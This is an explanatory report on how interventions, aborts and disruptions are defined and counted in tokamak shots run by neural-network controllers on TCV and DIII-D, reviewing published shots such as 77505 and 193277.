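# Interventions, aborts and disruptions reported in learned-control tokamak shots on TCV, DIII-D and KSTAR

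## What counts as an intervention, an abort or a disruption in a tokamak shot?

A tokamak is a fusion research machine that holds a plasma, a hot and electrically charged gas, inside a doughnut-shaped vacuum chamber. The word comes from a Russian acronym for a toroidal chamber with magnetic coils, according to ITER's *How does it work?* The US Department of Energy (DOE) describes three sets of coils: toroidal field coils, a central solenoid and poloidal field coils. The solenoid acts like one winding of a transformer and drives a current through the plasma, while the poloidal coils hold the plasma in place and shape it.

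Since about 2020, research groups have used machine-learned software to control real plasmas, or to plan their course in advance, on the tokamaks TCV (Switzerland), DIII-D (United States) and KSTAR (South Korea). In any such experiment, a safety system or an operator may intervene, and the plasma may be lost. Counting these events requires careful definitions because they range from a command trimmed for a millisecond to a violent loss of the plasma, and papers use different terms for them.

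### The course of a shot

A shot, or discharge, is one run of a tokamak, from the formation of the plasma to its end. On these machines it lasts from about one second to tens of seconds. Fitzpatrick (2025) describes the usual phases in *A Simple Model of Current Ramp-Up and Ramp-Down in Tokamaks*. The plasma starts small and round, with little current, and grows during the ramp-up as the current rises. In the flat top, the current stays constant while external heating brings the plasma to its peak temperature. The ramp-down is the ramp-up in reverse. Some learned-control work covers only the flat top, such as *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025), whose training data and control experiments both come from that phase.

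A disruption is a sudden loss of the plasma's confinement and current, and it can damage the machine. Ramping the current up or down too quickly makes a disruption more likely. Fitzpatrick explains that when the current falls too quickly, the remaining current concentrates in the core, which makes the plasma prone to tearing modes, instabilities that break and rejoin magnetic field lines. In his model, the shortest completely safe ramp for JET, a large European tokamak, takes 4.2 seconds. Ending a shot early is therefore risky, even when it is done for safety.

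The plasma control system (PCS) is the real-time software that reads the sensors and commands the coils, heating and gas. It runs several control loops at once. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these loops on DIII-D. One corrects the plasma's shape 4,000 times a second through 18 coils, and the other holds its vertical position 20,000 times a second. The PCS adds their commands together. The vertical loop has to be fast because of vertical displacement events (VDEs), in which the plasma drifts up or down into the wall.

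### Learned controllers, learned plans and the handover

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error against a score. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues wrote a reward function that scored each moment of a simulated TCV shot by how close the plasma came to its targets. Their algorithm ran thousands of simulators in parallel, usually for one to three days, and adjusted a neural network to raise its score. The network then ran on the real machine without further tuning. Every tenth of a millisecond, it turned magnetic measurements into voltage commands for 19 coils.

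During training, the simulation stopped and the network received a large penalty whenever the simulated plasma crossed a forbidden limit. Degrave and colleagues call this a termination. These terminations are not aborts because they did not end a real plasma.

A conventional controller formed the plasma, and at a preset time (0.0872 seconds in one demonstration) the PCS passed control to the network. This moment is the handover, and the control window is the part of the shot under learned control. The handover can also be gradual. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) describes a later TCV design that blended the pre-programmed targets into the network's targets over 25 milliseconds. On DIII-D the learned module can take over in the middle of a shot, which let Subbotin and colleagues test it at the end of shots without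 disturbing other scientific programmes.

All of these are learned controllers, meaning that machine learning produced the mapping from measurements to commands and that the mapping runs in feedback, using current sensor readings. A learned plan is instead a trajectory fixed in advance. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (Wang, So and colleagues, 2024) defines a control policy as a function π that gives an action for each observation, a_t = π(o_t), and a trajectory as a fixed list of actions a_0, a_1, …, a_T. Running a policy in a simulator and recording its actions produces a trajectory. Wang, So and colleagues favour a library of such trajectories for machines where a disruption would be very costly, because engineers can inspect each one and test it in a better simulator before the shot.

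A learned plan cannot respond when the real plasma departs from the simulated one. A safety layer can check, alter or refuse each command that a learned controller issues during a shot. A learned plan makes no decisions once the shot begins, so there is nothing to override, though protection systems can still end the shot early. For shots that follow a learned plan, this report therefore counts aborts and disruptions but not interventions.

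Some designs mix learned and hand-written parts. In the TCV design of Wang, Mele and colleagues, the network outputs targets for the coil currents, and conventional controllers turn those into voltages. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that compares a learned estimate of the probability of a tearing mode with fixed thresholds. Above 10%, one microwave source moves to where it can suppress the mode, and above 20% a second one follows. Both designs count as learned controllers here because they have a learned mapping inside the feedback loop. Normal operation of the conventional stage does not count as an intervention, and neither does normal operation of DIII-D's fast vertical loop when the operators leave it running beside the learned controller. The use of that loop is still worth recording as a condition of the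 shot, because it makes the network's task easier.

### From a clipped command to a lost plasma

An intervention is any event in the control window in which something other than the learned controller changes, blocks or replaces its command. The mildest kind is clipping, which replaces a command beyond a set limit with the limit itself. PACMAN, the DIII-D framework of Rothstein and colleagues, sets a minimum and a maximum for the gas valves, beam heating and microwave heating, and limits the mirror angles and the currents in some of the coils. If a model outputs more heating power than the maximum, the plasma gets the maximum. The network of Subbotin and colleagues only issues commands between −10 and +10, which spans the whole range of the power supply. A command at either end of that scale is not an intervention, because nothing outside the network has changed it.

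A controller can also skip a cycle. PACMAN checks its inputs for faults, such as a plasma reconstruction that did not converge, a temperature that is not above zero, or a measurement that is too old. If an essential input fails the check, the model does not run in that cycle and the controller computes no command. PACMAN also sends no command to an actuator when two controllers issue conflicting commands for it. Rothstein and colleagues chose this behavior for safety, but concede that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action.

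Switching to a fallback controller, which is simpler and usually conventional, is a more serious step. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (Vu, Felici and colleagues, 2020) describes the nearest well-documented example, a supervisor built for TCV with no learned parts. It rates how dangerous each abnormal event is and selects one of five kinds of scenario: normal, recovery, backup, soft shutdown or disruption mitigation. For one type of tearing mode, the backup scenario gives the pressure or heating control a new target and adds a task to stabilise the mode. Such a supervisor could replace a learned controller with the backup while the shot continued. Operators can change the danger thresholds between shots, so the same controller behaviour might trigger a switch on one shot but not on the next.

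An abort is an unplanned early end of the shot or of learned control, whether software, hardware or an operator orders it. An early ramp-down is the gentler form. The TCV supervisor's soft shutdown cuts the beam heating and the gas in a controlled way when the plasma comes too close to its density limit, or when the beams have used 95% of their energy allowance. Vu and colleagues report that in TCV shot 65566 the order came too late, and the plasma disrupted before the soft shutdown began.

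A hardware interlock monitors a few signals and switches equipment off regardless of what the controller is commanding. *The Implementation of KSTAR Fast Interlock System Using c-RIO* (Kim, Tak and Hong, 2017) describes one that stops the heating if the plasma current falls below a threshold, if the PCS reports a fault, or if the beam armour or the wall components get too hot. The interlock's logic runs every 10 microseconds. A heating stop is an intervention if it removes power that a learned controller was commanding, and an abort only if the shot or the learned control ends with it.

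An interlock trip can also cause a disruption. In TCV shot 87970, the protection system misidentified a deliberate early ramp-down as a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused a real one.

Disruption mitigation is the emergency injection of gas or frozen pellets when a disruption can no longer be avoided. It reduces the damage, but the plasma is still lost, and Wang, So and colleagues describe it as a last resort that is expected to put considerable stress on the machine. An unmitigated disruption is the worst outcome. If the plasma disrupts while the learned controller has full control and no other system has acted, the shot counts as a disruption without an intervention.

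A planned return to conventional control is not an intervention, an abort or a disruption. Many experiments give the learned controller a fixed time window. Degrave and colleagues, for example, held two separate plasma "droplets" in TCV for a 200-millisecond control window, and the length of that window does not indicate how well the network performed. If learned control ended at a time programmed before the shot began, the controller finished its task. If a paper shows learned control ending but gives no reason, the entry is "not stated".

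### What a published figure can show

A disruption is hard to hide in a plot of plasma current. Sweeney, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical analysis of m/n = 2/1 locked and quasi-stationary modes*, identified disruptions in about 22,500 DIII-D shots from that signal alone. They took the shortest time in which the plasma lost 60% of its flat-top current, divided it by 0.6, and called the shot disruptive if the result was under 40 milliseconds. A drop that fast looks vertical on a time axis several seconds long. The threshold is specific to DIII-D, and they set it strictly, accepting that it would miss some slower disruptions during ramp-down.

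The current trace shows that a disruption happened but gives much less information about its cause. Sweeney and colleagues had to go through 114 disruptive shots by hand to identify the causes. About 40% were vertical displacement events (VDEs) or disruptions that the operators had induced, for instance by injecting gas or pellets, and about 15% lacked the data needed to find a cause. They had the machine's full archive, which contains far more data than a reader can get from a journal figure.

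| Event | Counted as | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped command | Intervention | Only if the figure plots the command before and after the limit; otherwise a log |
| Skipped cycle | Intervention | A log |
| Switch to a fallback controller | Intervention; also an abort if learned control ends early | A plotted mode signal, or a statement by the authors |
| Early ramp-down | Abort | The current trace, if the planned current is drawn beside it |
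| Interlock trip | Intervention or abort | Heating or coil power drops to zero; the cause needs a statement |
| Disruption mitigation | Disruption, mitigated | The current trace; the injection needs its own signal or a statement |
| Unmitigated disruption | Disruption | The current trace |

The small events are too brief to see in a printed plot. DIII-D's learned shape controller issues a command every 250 microseconds, so a three-second window contains 12,000 commands, and one missing command would be narrower than the printed line. Even a complete log from the learned controller's own module could miss some clipping, because many of PACMAN's limits are repeated at lower levels of the DIII-D control system, as Rothstein and colleagues note.

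Some logs of this kind exist. PACMAN's input checks show the control room which data failed during the last shot. KSTAR's interlock has counters that record when each fault occurred, and Kim, Tak and Hong (2019), in *The implementation and operation of the 4th version of KSTAR Fast Interlock*, found that they helped trace the sources of faults after the 2018 campaign. Papers may leave these records out, so a figure with no visible clipping is weak evidence that no clipping took place. When a paper doesn't mention such events, this report records their number as "not stated" rather than zero.

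### The counting rules

The numerator is a number of shots, so each shot counts at most once under each of the three headings (intervention, abort and disruption), however many times a limit clipped its commands. The three totals should not be added together, because one shot can appear under all three headings, and an abort that stops a learned controller in its control window is by definition also an intervention. Only disruptions inside the control window count toward the learned controller's rate. An earlier disruption is attributed to the conventional controller. A disruption after a planned return is noted separately, since the learned controller may have left the plasma in a bad state. For a learned plan, the part of the shot that follows the plan replaces the control window.

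The rate of interventions, aborts or disruptions can be calculated over the shots attempted, the shots that reached handover to the learned controller, or the shots shown in the paper. The second is the right denominator for judging a learned controller, but papers often allow only the third. Disruption research also uses several denominators. Sweeney and colleagues define three rates: disrupted shots over all shots, disruptive locked modes (tearing modes that have stopped rotating) over all locked modes, and disruptive locked modes over shots with a locked mode. Their database shows that disruptions were common on the machine they studied long before a neural network controlled it. It contains 5,783 disruptions, about one for every four shots, and 666 of them occurred within the first second.

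The third quantity is exposure, the total number of seconds under learned control. This also has a precedent in *Plasma State Monitoring and Disruption Characterization using Multimodal VAEs* (2025), which defines disruptivity as the number of disruptions per second for plasmas in a given range of conditions.

An invented session of ten shots shows how much the choice matters. In the first shot, no plasma forms. The second disrupts during the ramp-up, under conventional control. The other eight reach handover, each with two seconds of control planned. Five of them run to the planned end, an interlock stops one after one second without a disruption, and two disrupt after half a second each. The team then publishes two of the shots that ran to the planned end and one that disrupted.

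| Denominator | Shots | Disruptions in the control window | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shots attempted | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Shots reaching handover | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Shots shown | 3 | 1 | 33% |

If the team had shown a third clean shot instead of the disruption, the last rate would be zero. The first rate would be 30% if a reader carelessly included the ramp-up disruption. The interlock trip gives an abort rate of one in eight among shots that reached handover, but the paper doesn't mention the trip. All of these figures describe the same day's work, and none accounts for the statistical uncertainty of such small counts.

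The eight control windows total 12 seconds, so the exposure rate is one disruption per six seconds of learned control. At a constant rate, about 28% of shots with a two-second window would disrupt, compared with about 3% of shots with a 0.2-second window. A constant rate is only a rough assumption, because real disruptions cluster around transitions and operating limits. But it shows why disruption-free records over 200-millisecond windows on TCV and three-second windows on DIII-D would not be equivalent, even with the same number of shots.

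## What happened in the TCV shots run by neural-network magnetic controllers?

Two papers describe TCV shots in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning commanded the magnetic coils directly. Degrave and colleagues published the first in 2022. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reported four more shots. A third paper, by a different team in 2026, describes a network with a narrower role. The three papers present 15 shots as their main experiments on TCV. Two of these disrupted, one because the network lost control of the plasma and the other because a protection system switched off hardware during a deliberate manoeuvre.

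### One network for 19 coils

In conventional magnetic control, engineers calculate a set of coil currents before the shot, then add separate feedback loops for the plasma current, the radial position, the vertical position and usually the shape. Degrave and colleagues replaced all of this with one neural network. Its inputs were 92 magnetic and coil-current readings and the targets for that moment. It had 50 microseconds to calculate each set of 19 voltages, because TCV's control system needed the other half of the cycle for signal processing and logging.

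After the handover, the network also controlled the plasma's vertical position, which a separate fast loop can control on DIII-D. Vertical control is hard because a plasma that is taller than it is wide is vertically unstable. The magnetic field that stretches it also pushes it further in whichever direction it starts to drift.

The network would not be tuned on the machine, so it had to cope with conditions that nobody could know in advance. To prepare it, the team varied the simulated plasma's pressure, current profile and resistivity during training, within ranges taken from past experiments. Some of the simulator's terminations kept the network away from conditions that the simulator models badly, and others taught it operating limits such as the maximum coil current. Degrave and colleagues describe no software that checked these limits during a real shot.

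### The seven main shots of 2022

The paper presents six demonstrations on TCV and one unheated test. The errors in the table are root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large errors.

| Experiment | Control window | Reported outcome | Error in current; in boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic demonstration | From 0.0872 s; errors given for 0.1 to 1.0 s | Completed every step | 0.62 kA; 0.75 cm |
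| High elongation | Length not stated | Held a plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide | 1.2 kA; 1.6 cm |
| ITER-like shape, unheated test | From 0.0872 s; end not stated | Closely matched the heated shot until heating began | Not stated |
| ITER-like shape, heated | From 0.0872 s; end not stated | Kept control as the pressure rose | 2.6 kA; 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity | Length not stated | Reached the target shape | 3.5 kA; 1.3 cm |
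| Snowflake | Length not stated | Brought two X-points from 34 cm apart to 6.6 cm | 0.50 kA; 0.65 cm |
| Droplets | 200 ms | Held two separate plasmas for the whole window | Not stated |

The basic demonstration was a condensed version of an ordinary shot. The network steadied the current at 110 kA, raised it to 150 kA, stretched the plasma and moved it vertically by 10 cm. It then created an X-point, a place where the magnetic field in the plasma's cross-section falls to zero and the plasma's boundary crosses itself. X-points let operators steer the plasma's exhaust towards chosen parts of the wall. Finally, the network undid these changes and lowered the current to 70 kA to prepare for a safe shutdown. Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kA and 2 cm reasonable, and the network's errors were well below both limits.

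The high-elongation shot was a much harder test of vertical control because its instability had a growth rate of more than 1.4 kHz, compared with 150 Hz in the basic demonstration. At 1.4 kHz, a small drift grows almost threefold in about 0.7 milliseconds, during which the network can send roughly seven commands.

The team ran the same network twice for the ITER-like shape. Shot 70599 had no external heating. In shot 70600, beams of neutral particles began heating the plasma at 0.65 seconds, and it entered H-mode, a state in which plasma holds its energy better but behaves considerably differently. The two shots were very similar up to 0.65 seconds, which is useful evidence of repeatability, although it comes from a single pair.

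Negative triangularity gives the plasma a cross-section shaped like a backwards D. Physicists study it because it confines energy well without the steep pressure drop at the edge that is typical of H-mode. In the droplet shot, the team disconnected one coil because they judged its fast radial fields unnecessary. They had also disabled that coil in the simulator, so the disconnection was planned and does not count as an intervention.

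Degrave and colleagues mention no intervention, abort or disruption in any of the seven shots. The errors reported for the basic demonstration cover the period up to 1.0 second, and the droplets lasted for their full 200 milliseconds, so neither plasma disrupted in those periods. In the other five shots the network reached its targets, but the paper gives no end time for learned control. Most of the simulated training episodes lasted one second, which is only a rough guide to the intended length. Degrave and colleagues also do not state how the shots ended once the network had finished.

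Seven is also a minimum, because supplementary figures show parts of further experiments, though some of these may overlap with the seven. In one, the network's only task was to hold the plasma's position and current, and it made the plasma round, which removes the vertical instability. The captions for these experiments give no shot numbers or explanation of how the shots ended. A 2023 talk on behalf of Degrave and colleagues also showed early shots.

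### Power supplies that stuck at zero

The 2022 paper describes one hardware problem. To reverse the current in a coil, the power supply has to take it through zero. If the controller requests too low a voltage at that point, the supply can get stuck at zero current for an extended period, which can make control less precise or even unstable.

The team found the fault hard to simulate, so they discouraged the conditions that cause it by adding a reward term that penalized coil currents near zero. The network learned to request a high voltage and cross zero quickly. A recording from TCV shows it doing so.

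A stuck power supply is better recorded as an equipment fault than as an intervention. No other controller, safety system or person overrules the network's command. The command reaches the supply unchanged, but the supply fails to carry it out. The number of shots affected is not stated.

### The advice on machine protection

Degrave and colleagues trained the networks to avoid simulated conditions that correspond to disruptions, but write that the controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". For tokamaks that cannot tolerate certain kinds of disruption, they advise using a protection layer during experiments, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

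This advice comes in a passage about moving the method to other tokamaks, and its wording suggests that the researchers considered disruptions on TCV tolerable. Losing a shot there wastes little time. According to DeepMind (2022), the AI company that developed the networks with TCV's Swiss operators, the machine sustains a plasma for up to three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset.

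Degrave and colleagues do not report a fallback controller or an interlock acting in any of their TCV shots, but they also do not state that the machine ran without one. TCV has a disruption detector that can disable hardware, which the 2026 team describes as part of the machine's legacy protection. It may well have been active in 2022, but Degrave and colleagues do not say whether it was.

### Three shots from 2023 without a reported disruption

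Tracey and colleagues wanted to make the networks more accurate and quicker to train. To improve accuracy, they mainly changed the reward. The 2022 version gave the maximum reward once an error was small enough, so the network gained nothing by reducing it further. A stricter version kept rewarding improvement until the error reached zero.

Shots 77621 and 77501 tested two networks on a simple task. In each shot, the network took over at 0.45 seconds and was meant to hold the plasma's current and shape fixed for one second. The network in 77621 had been trained with the older reward and updated software, and the one in 77501 with the stricter reward.

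| Shot | Reward used in training | Boundary error in simulation | Boundary error on TCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77621 | Older | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| 77501 | Stricter | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but gave the worse result on TCV. In shot 77501, the error started low and grew during the shot. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the range covered in training, and that the more precise network may have been less robust to this. They offer this as a hypothesis, and one shot per network is not enough to confirm it. Both shots still had smaller errors than shot 70362, in which an older learned controller had an error of 1.209 cm on the same task.

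The team did not report an intervention or abort in either shot. They calculated the boundary error throughout the one-second window, so probably neither plasma disrupted before the window ended.

Shot 77620 repeated the sequence from the basic demonstration of 2022 to test a training shortcut. Simulating a one-second shot takes about five hours, so the team split it into three pieces and trained the network on them in parallel. The pieces did not join up exactly, so the network could in principle have learned to make sudden changes in the coil currents at the joins, which would be harmful on a real machine. Tracey and colleagues report that the shot went as expected, with no noticeable effects of this kind. They do not give error figures, the length of the control window, or how the shot ended.

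### How shot 77505 disrupted

The fourth shot had a much harder target, a snowflake configuration, in which two X-points lie close together and spread the plasma's exhaust over more places on the wall. Normally only one X-point is active, meaning the plasma's boundary runs through it. The network had to form a snowflake and then bring the two X-points closer, towards the "perfect" snowflake in which they meet.

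The network took over at 0.45 seconds, formed the snowflake with the X-points 34 cm apart, and brought them to the target separation of 6.7 cm. A vertical instability disrupted the plasma at 1.0278 seconds, 0.5778 seconds after the handover.

Tracey and colleagues inspected the data, which suggested that the network had trouble keeping the plasma's shape consistent. Its vertical oscillations grew, the active X-point switched between the two candidates, and the network lost control.

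The plasma's boundary is a contour of magnetic flux, much like a contour line on a map, and the active X-point is the one whose contour encloses the plasma. As two X-points approach each other, their flux values become nearly equal, so a small movement of the plasma can change which of them sets the boundary, making part of the boundary jump. The network then has to correct a different shape while the plasma is still moving up and down, and the vertical instability leaves very little time for mistakes. It is unclear from the published account whether the oscillation caused the switching, the switching fed the oscillation, or each made the other worse.

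Under the counting rules, shot 77505 is a disruption inside the control window with no reported intervention. Tracey and colleagues mention no fallback controller, interlock or disruption mitigation. The network commanded every coil, including the in-vessel coil that controls vertical position, so this is the clearest failure of learned control among the published TCV shots. The paper includes no attempt at the same task with a conventional controller, so it is unclear whether one would have done better.

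Tracey and colleagues give an average X-point error of 1.74 cm for shot 77505, compared with 3.66 cm for shot 70755, the snowflake shot of 2022. The average for 77505 covers only the time when the network had the plasma under control, so it leaves out the final loss of control, when the errors would have been largest. Shot 77505 tracked the X-points more closely while it lasted, but it ended in a disruption. The 2022 paper reports no disruption for 70755.

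The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the text gives a 59.7% reduction in X-point error but the two averages in the accompanying table give about 52%. The boundary error was slightly larger than in 2022.

In simulation, the X-point error had been only 0.27 cm. On TCV it was more than six times as large, even before the plasma was lost. Shots 77501 and 77505 both used networks trained with stricter rewards, and both did much worse on the machine than in the simulator. Two shots are too few to show that the stricter rewards were the cause, but they support the team's conclusion that further gains in simulation would soon matter less than the gap between the simulator and the machine.

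One disruption in four shots sounds like a high rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 81%.

### Learned feedback on TCV in 2026

The network in the 2026 design by Wang and colleagues has a smaller role. It only sets targets for the coil currents, while conventional controllers maintain vertical stability. The team chose this arrangement partly for safety, because engineers can add machine protection in the conventional layer between the network and the hardware. A failure like that of shot 77505 would therefore be harder to attribute to the network.

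Wang and colleagues describe four shots under this kind of control. In 86708 and 86713, they heated a plasma with one active X-point to see whether the change in pressure would disturb its shape. Both shots succeeded, and the boundary error was about 7 mm in the later phase of 86708. Shot 89936 used an asymmetric plasma with two X-points. The network balanced the X-points better than TCV's standard controller did, but not as well as a conventional controller that measured and corrected the shape directly. Wang and colleagues report no intervention, abort or disruption in these three shots.

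In shot 87970, the protection system misidentified a ramp-down as a disruption. Before that, the network had taken over at 0.175 seconds and balanced the two X-points of a symmetric plasma more accurately, on average, than either of two conventional controllers. The team had also planned to test early shutdown, using a simple hand-written program that monitored how much longer the central solenoid could drive the plasma current and would trigger a ramp-down when the reserve ran low.

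The plasma current and elongation began to fall as requested, but the current fell fast enough to trigger TCV's disruption detector, and the plasma was lost.

This shot counts as an intervention, an abort and a disruption. The protection system blocked the controller's commands (the intervention) and ended the ramp-down early (the abort), and the plasma disrupted. The ramp-down order itself was not an abort, because the team had planned the test.

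Wang and colleagues argue that the controller did not cause the disruption and that the shot exposed an integration problem. They propose either changing the detector's thresholds to allow fast, intentional ramp-downs or coordinating such manoeuvres with the protection system in advance. Their account of the cause is convincing, since the current was following the request when the detector acted. But the shot still belongs in the count, because a learned controller has to work alongside the machine's protection systems. The shot also complicates the advice from 2022, because an interlock protects the machine only if it can distinguish a dangerous event from an intended manoeuvre.

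Before the four published shots, the team's first experiments produced radial instabilities, which the paper mentions only in an appendix. The instabilities seemed to be connected with a model of the electric currents in the vessel wall. This model was part of the conventional calculation of coil voltages, not of the network. The team never found the root cause, but the experiments succeeded after they removed the vessel model. The paper does not give the number of earlier shots or report whether any of them disrupted. A success rate based on the four published shots would therefore leave out at least some of the failures.

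Other recent TCV work adds no shots to the count. Grandin, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a fast control-oriented, physics-informed surrogate model for plasma equilibrium*, tested a network that estimates the plasma's magnetic field. It ran on TCV's control computer alongside the active control system during real shots but sent no commands, and it guided a controller only in simulation. Researchers have also used machine learning to plan ramp-downs on TCV, but those plans are not feedback control.

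There may be other learned-feedback shots on TCV. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists the tokamaks on which researchers have demonstrated magnetic control by reinforcement learning, and it cites only the 2022 paper for TCV. But the list omits the 2023 shots, so it is weak evidence that no others exist.

| Source | Main shots | Interventions | Aborts | Disruptions |
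|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrave and colleagues | 7 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tracey and colleagues | 4 | Not stated | Not stated | 1 (77505) |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | 1 (87970) | 1 (87970) | 1 (87970) |

The table leaves out shot 70362, the older comparison shot, because it may be one of the extra experiments in the 2022 paper's supplementary figures. In the first two rows, a network commanded the coils directly, and one of those 11 shots has a reported disruption. In the third row, conventional controllers kept the plasma stable, and the only reported disruption came from the protection system.

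## What happened in the DIII-D session on avoiding tearing modes?

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a DIII-D session in which a neural network adjusted a plasma's heating and shape to prevent tearing modes. Of the four shots discussed under learned control, two reached the planned end of the flat top and two disrupted. In one disrupted shot, a preset limit on heating power blocked the network's commands. In the other, the machine lost control of the plasma current.

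### A plasma that tears easily

Magnetic field lines spiral around a tokamak. The safety factor, q, is the number of times a line goes around the long way for each time it goes around the short way. Where q is a ratio of small whole numbers, the lines close on themselves and can break and rejoin to form separate loops called magnetic islands. The tearing mode most likely to cause a disruption grows where q equals 2.

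The team chose conditions that make this mode especially dangerous. They imitated the ITER baseline scenario, in which ITER, a large tokamak under construction, is meant to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power it receives. The scenario combines a low safety factor near the plasma's edge (q95, about 3) with slow rotation. The expected fusion gain rises with βN/q95², where βN is the normalized plasma pressure, so lowering q95 from 4 to 3 at the same βN raises it by about 78%.

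The low q95 also moves the q = 2 surface close to the wall, and slow rotation helps a tearing mode lock in place and cause a disruption. Many earlier DIII-D shots in this scenario had ended that way, so the team expected disruptions even without a learned controller.

### How the team estimated tearability

Physics simulations of tearing are too slow for real-time control, so the team used a neural network that Seo, Conlin and colleagues had trained on 639,555 moments from 8,505 DIII-D shots (*Multimodal Prediction of Tearing Instabilities in a Tokamak*). The network takes the current state of the plasma and a proposed setting for the heating, shape and other controls, and predicts βN and the tearability 25 milliseconds later. In tests, the chosen version scored 0.907 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, meaning it would rank a random unstable moment above a random stable one about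 91% of the time.

A tearing mode needs a seed, which is a magnetic disturbance large enough to start it growing. Seeds occur almost at random, so high tearability does not make a tearing mode certain. In shot 193211, the predicted tearability was close to 1 from about 2.5 seconds, but no tearing mode appeared until 3.8 seconds.

Two other test shots had almost identical programmed settings but opposite results. In shot 193207, a tearing mode appeared at 3.25 seconds, and the plasma disrupted at 3.8 seconds. Shot 193208 remained stable to the end. The only difference Seo, Conlin and colleagues identified at 3.0 seconds was that the plasma in 193207 had begun to rotate more slowly. Rothstein (2024), a co-author of both papers, listed non-reproducible shots among the difficulties of this research in seminar slides.

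The researchers also tried a simple form of avoidance in shot 193210. As the predicted tearability rose, the beam power dropped from 7 to 3 megawatts, and the prediction returned to zero. The plasma lasted more than another second before the tearability rose again and a tearing mode appeared. The researchers do not state whether the prediction triggered the power cut automatically or whether the plasma disrupted, so the count of learned-control shots excludes this one.

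### The controller and its reward

The controller is a second neural network, which Seo and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, using the prediction model as the simulator. It receives five plasma profiles: electron density, electron temperature, ion rotation, safety factor and pressure. Each profile has 33 values from the plasma's center to its edge. The network outputs commands for the total power of the heating beams and for the top triangularity, which describes how strongly the upper part of the plasma's cross-section is bent into a D shape.

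Each training step began with a set of profiles drawn at random from past experiments. The network chose a beam power and a triangularity, and the prediction model calculated βN and the tearability, T, 25 milliseconds later. The reward, R, depended on a threshold, k:

R = βN, if T is less than k

R = k − T, otherwise

Suppose that βN is 2.0 and the threshold k is 0.5. The network receives a reward of 2.0 if the tearability is 0.4, but −0.1 if it is 0.6, because crossing the threshold replaces the reward for pressure with a small penalty. The network therefore learns to raise the pressure only while keeping the tearability below the threshold. The team trained controllers with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A lower threshold makes the controller more cautious.

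They also checked the controller's responses to 1,000 plasma states from the experimental database. In the prediction model, the controller reduced the tearability in 98.6% of the states where T was above 0.5 and raised the pressure in 90.7% of those where T was below 0.5. This shows that the controller had learned the behavior it was rewarded for. It is weaker evidence about real plasmas, because the controller was trained and tested on the same model.

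### From a request to a command

The 2022 and 2023 networks on TCV set the coil voltages directly. The DIII-D network sets targets for the plasma shape and total beam power, and the PCS works out how to meet them. It calculates the coil currents needed for the shape and divides the power among eight beams. Because the beams point in different directions, the PCS can change the total power while limiting the torque, or twisting force, that they exert on the plasma. It kept the torque at or below 1 newton-metre and aimed to hold q95 near 3.

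*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* lists this controller among those that have run in PACMAN. PACMAN passes the controller's commands to a middle layer of software, which can accept or reject a request for total beam power according to configured limits. A limit counts as an intervention only if it changes or blocks the request.

Before the experiment, the researchers also worked to smooth the changes the network produced because some were too rapid, team member SangKyeun Kim said in Nuclear Engineering International. The magazine describes this as part of the simulated training, so it does not count as an intervention during a shot.

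### The reference shots

The paper describes six shots from the session, two of them under conventional control.

| Shot | Control | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional; βN target 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional; βN target 2.3 | Tearing mode at 2.6 s; disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Learned; k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s; disruption |
| 193280 | Learned; k = 0.5 | Reached the planned end of the flat top |
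| 193281 | Learned; k = 0.7 | Reached the planned end of the flat top |
| 193282 | Learned; k not stated; added radiofrequency heating | Lost control of the plasma current at 3.1 s; disrupted before the planned end of the flat top |

Shot 193266 was a reference shot with a pressure low enough to avoid tearing. Shot 193273 had a target βN about 35% higher. A tearing mode at 2.6 seconds caused a loss of pressure from which the plasma never recovered, and the plasma disrupted half a second later.

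When the team applied the prediction model to shot 193273 afterward, the tearability increased up to 200 milliseconds before the tearing mode appeared, which Seo and colleagues consider enough time to act. The estimate then fell to zero while the tearing mode was still present, because the model predicts the start of a tearing mode and does not detect an existing one. A plasma with low tearability late in a shot may therefore still have a tearing mode.

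### Shot 193277 and the lower limit on beam power

The most cautious network controlled shot 193277. It kept the estimated tearability below 0.2 until 5 seconds, but a large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds and the plasma disrupted. The team found afterward that the prediction model could have warned of the danger 300 milliseconds in advance. During the shot, the network responded to the danger by requesting less beam power, but the power was already at a preset lower limit, so the request had no effect.

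The team had set this limit to keep the plasma in H-mode, because with too little heating it can fall back into L-mode, which has poorer confinement. The limit worked independently of the network, and the team had not accounted for it during training. They had restricted the beam power to a range typical of this scenario, but that range evidently extended below the experiment's limit. The network had therefore learned to use power cuts that the control system would block.

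The low threshold made this conflict more likely. A network trained with k = 0.2 often requests less power, and in this shot the power frequently reached the lower limit. Seo and colleagues conclude that interference from the limit made the avoidance attempt fail.

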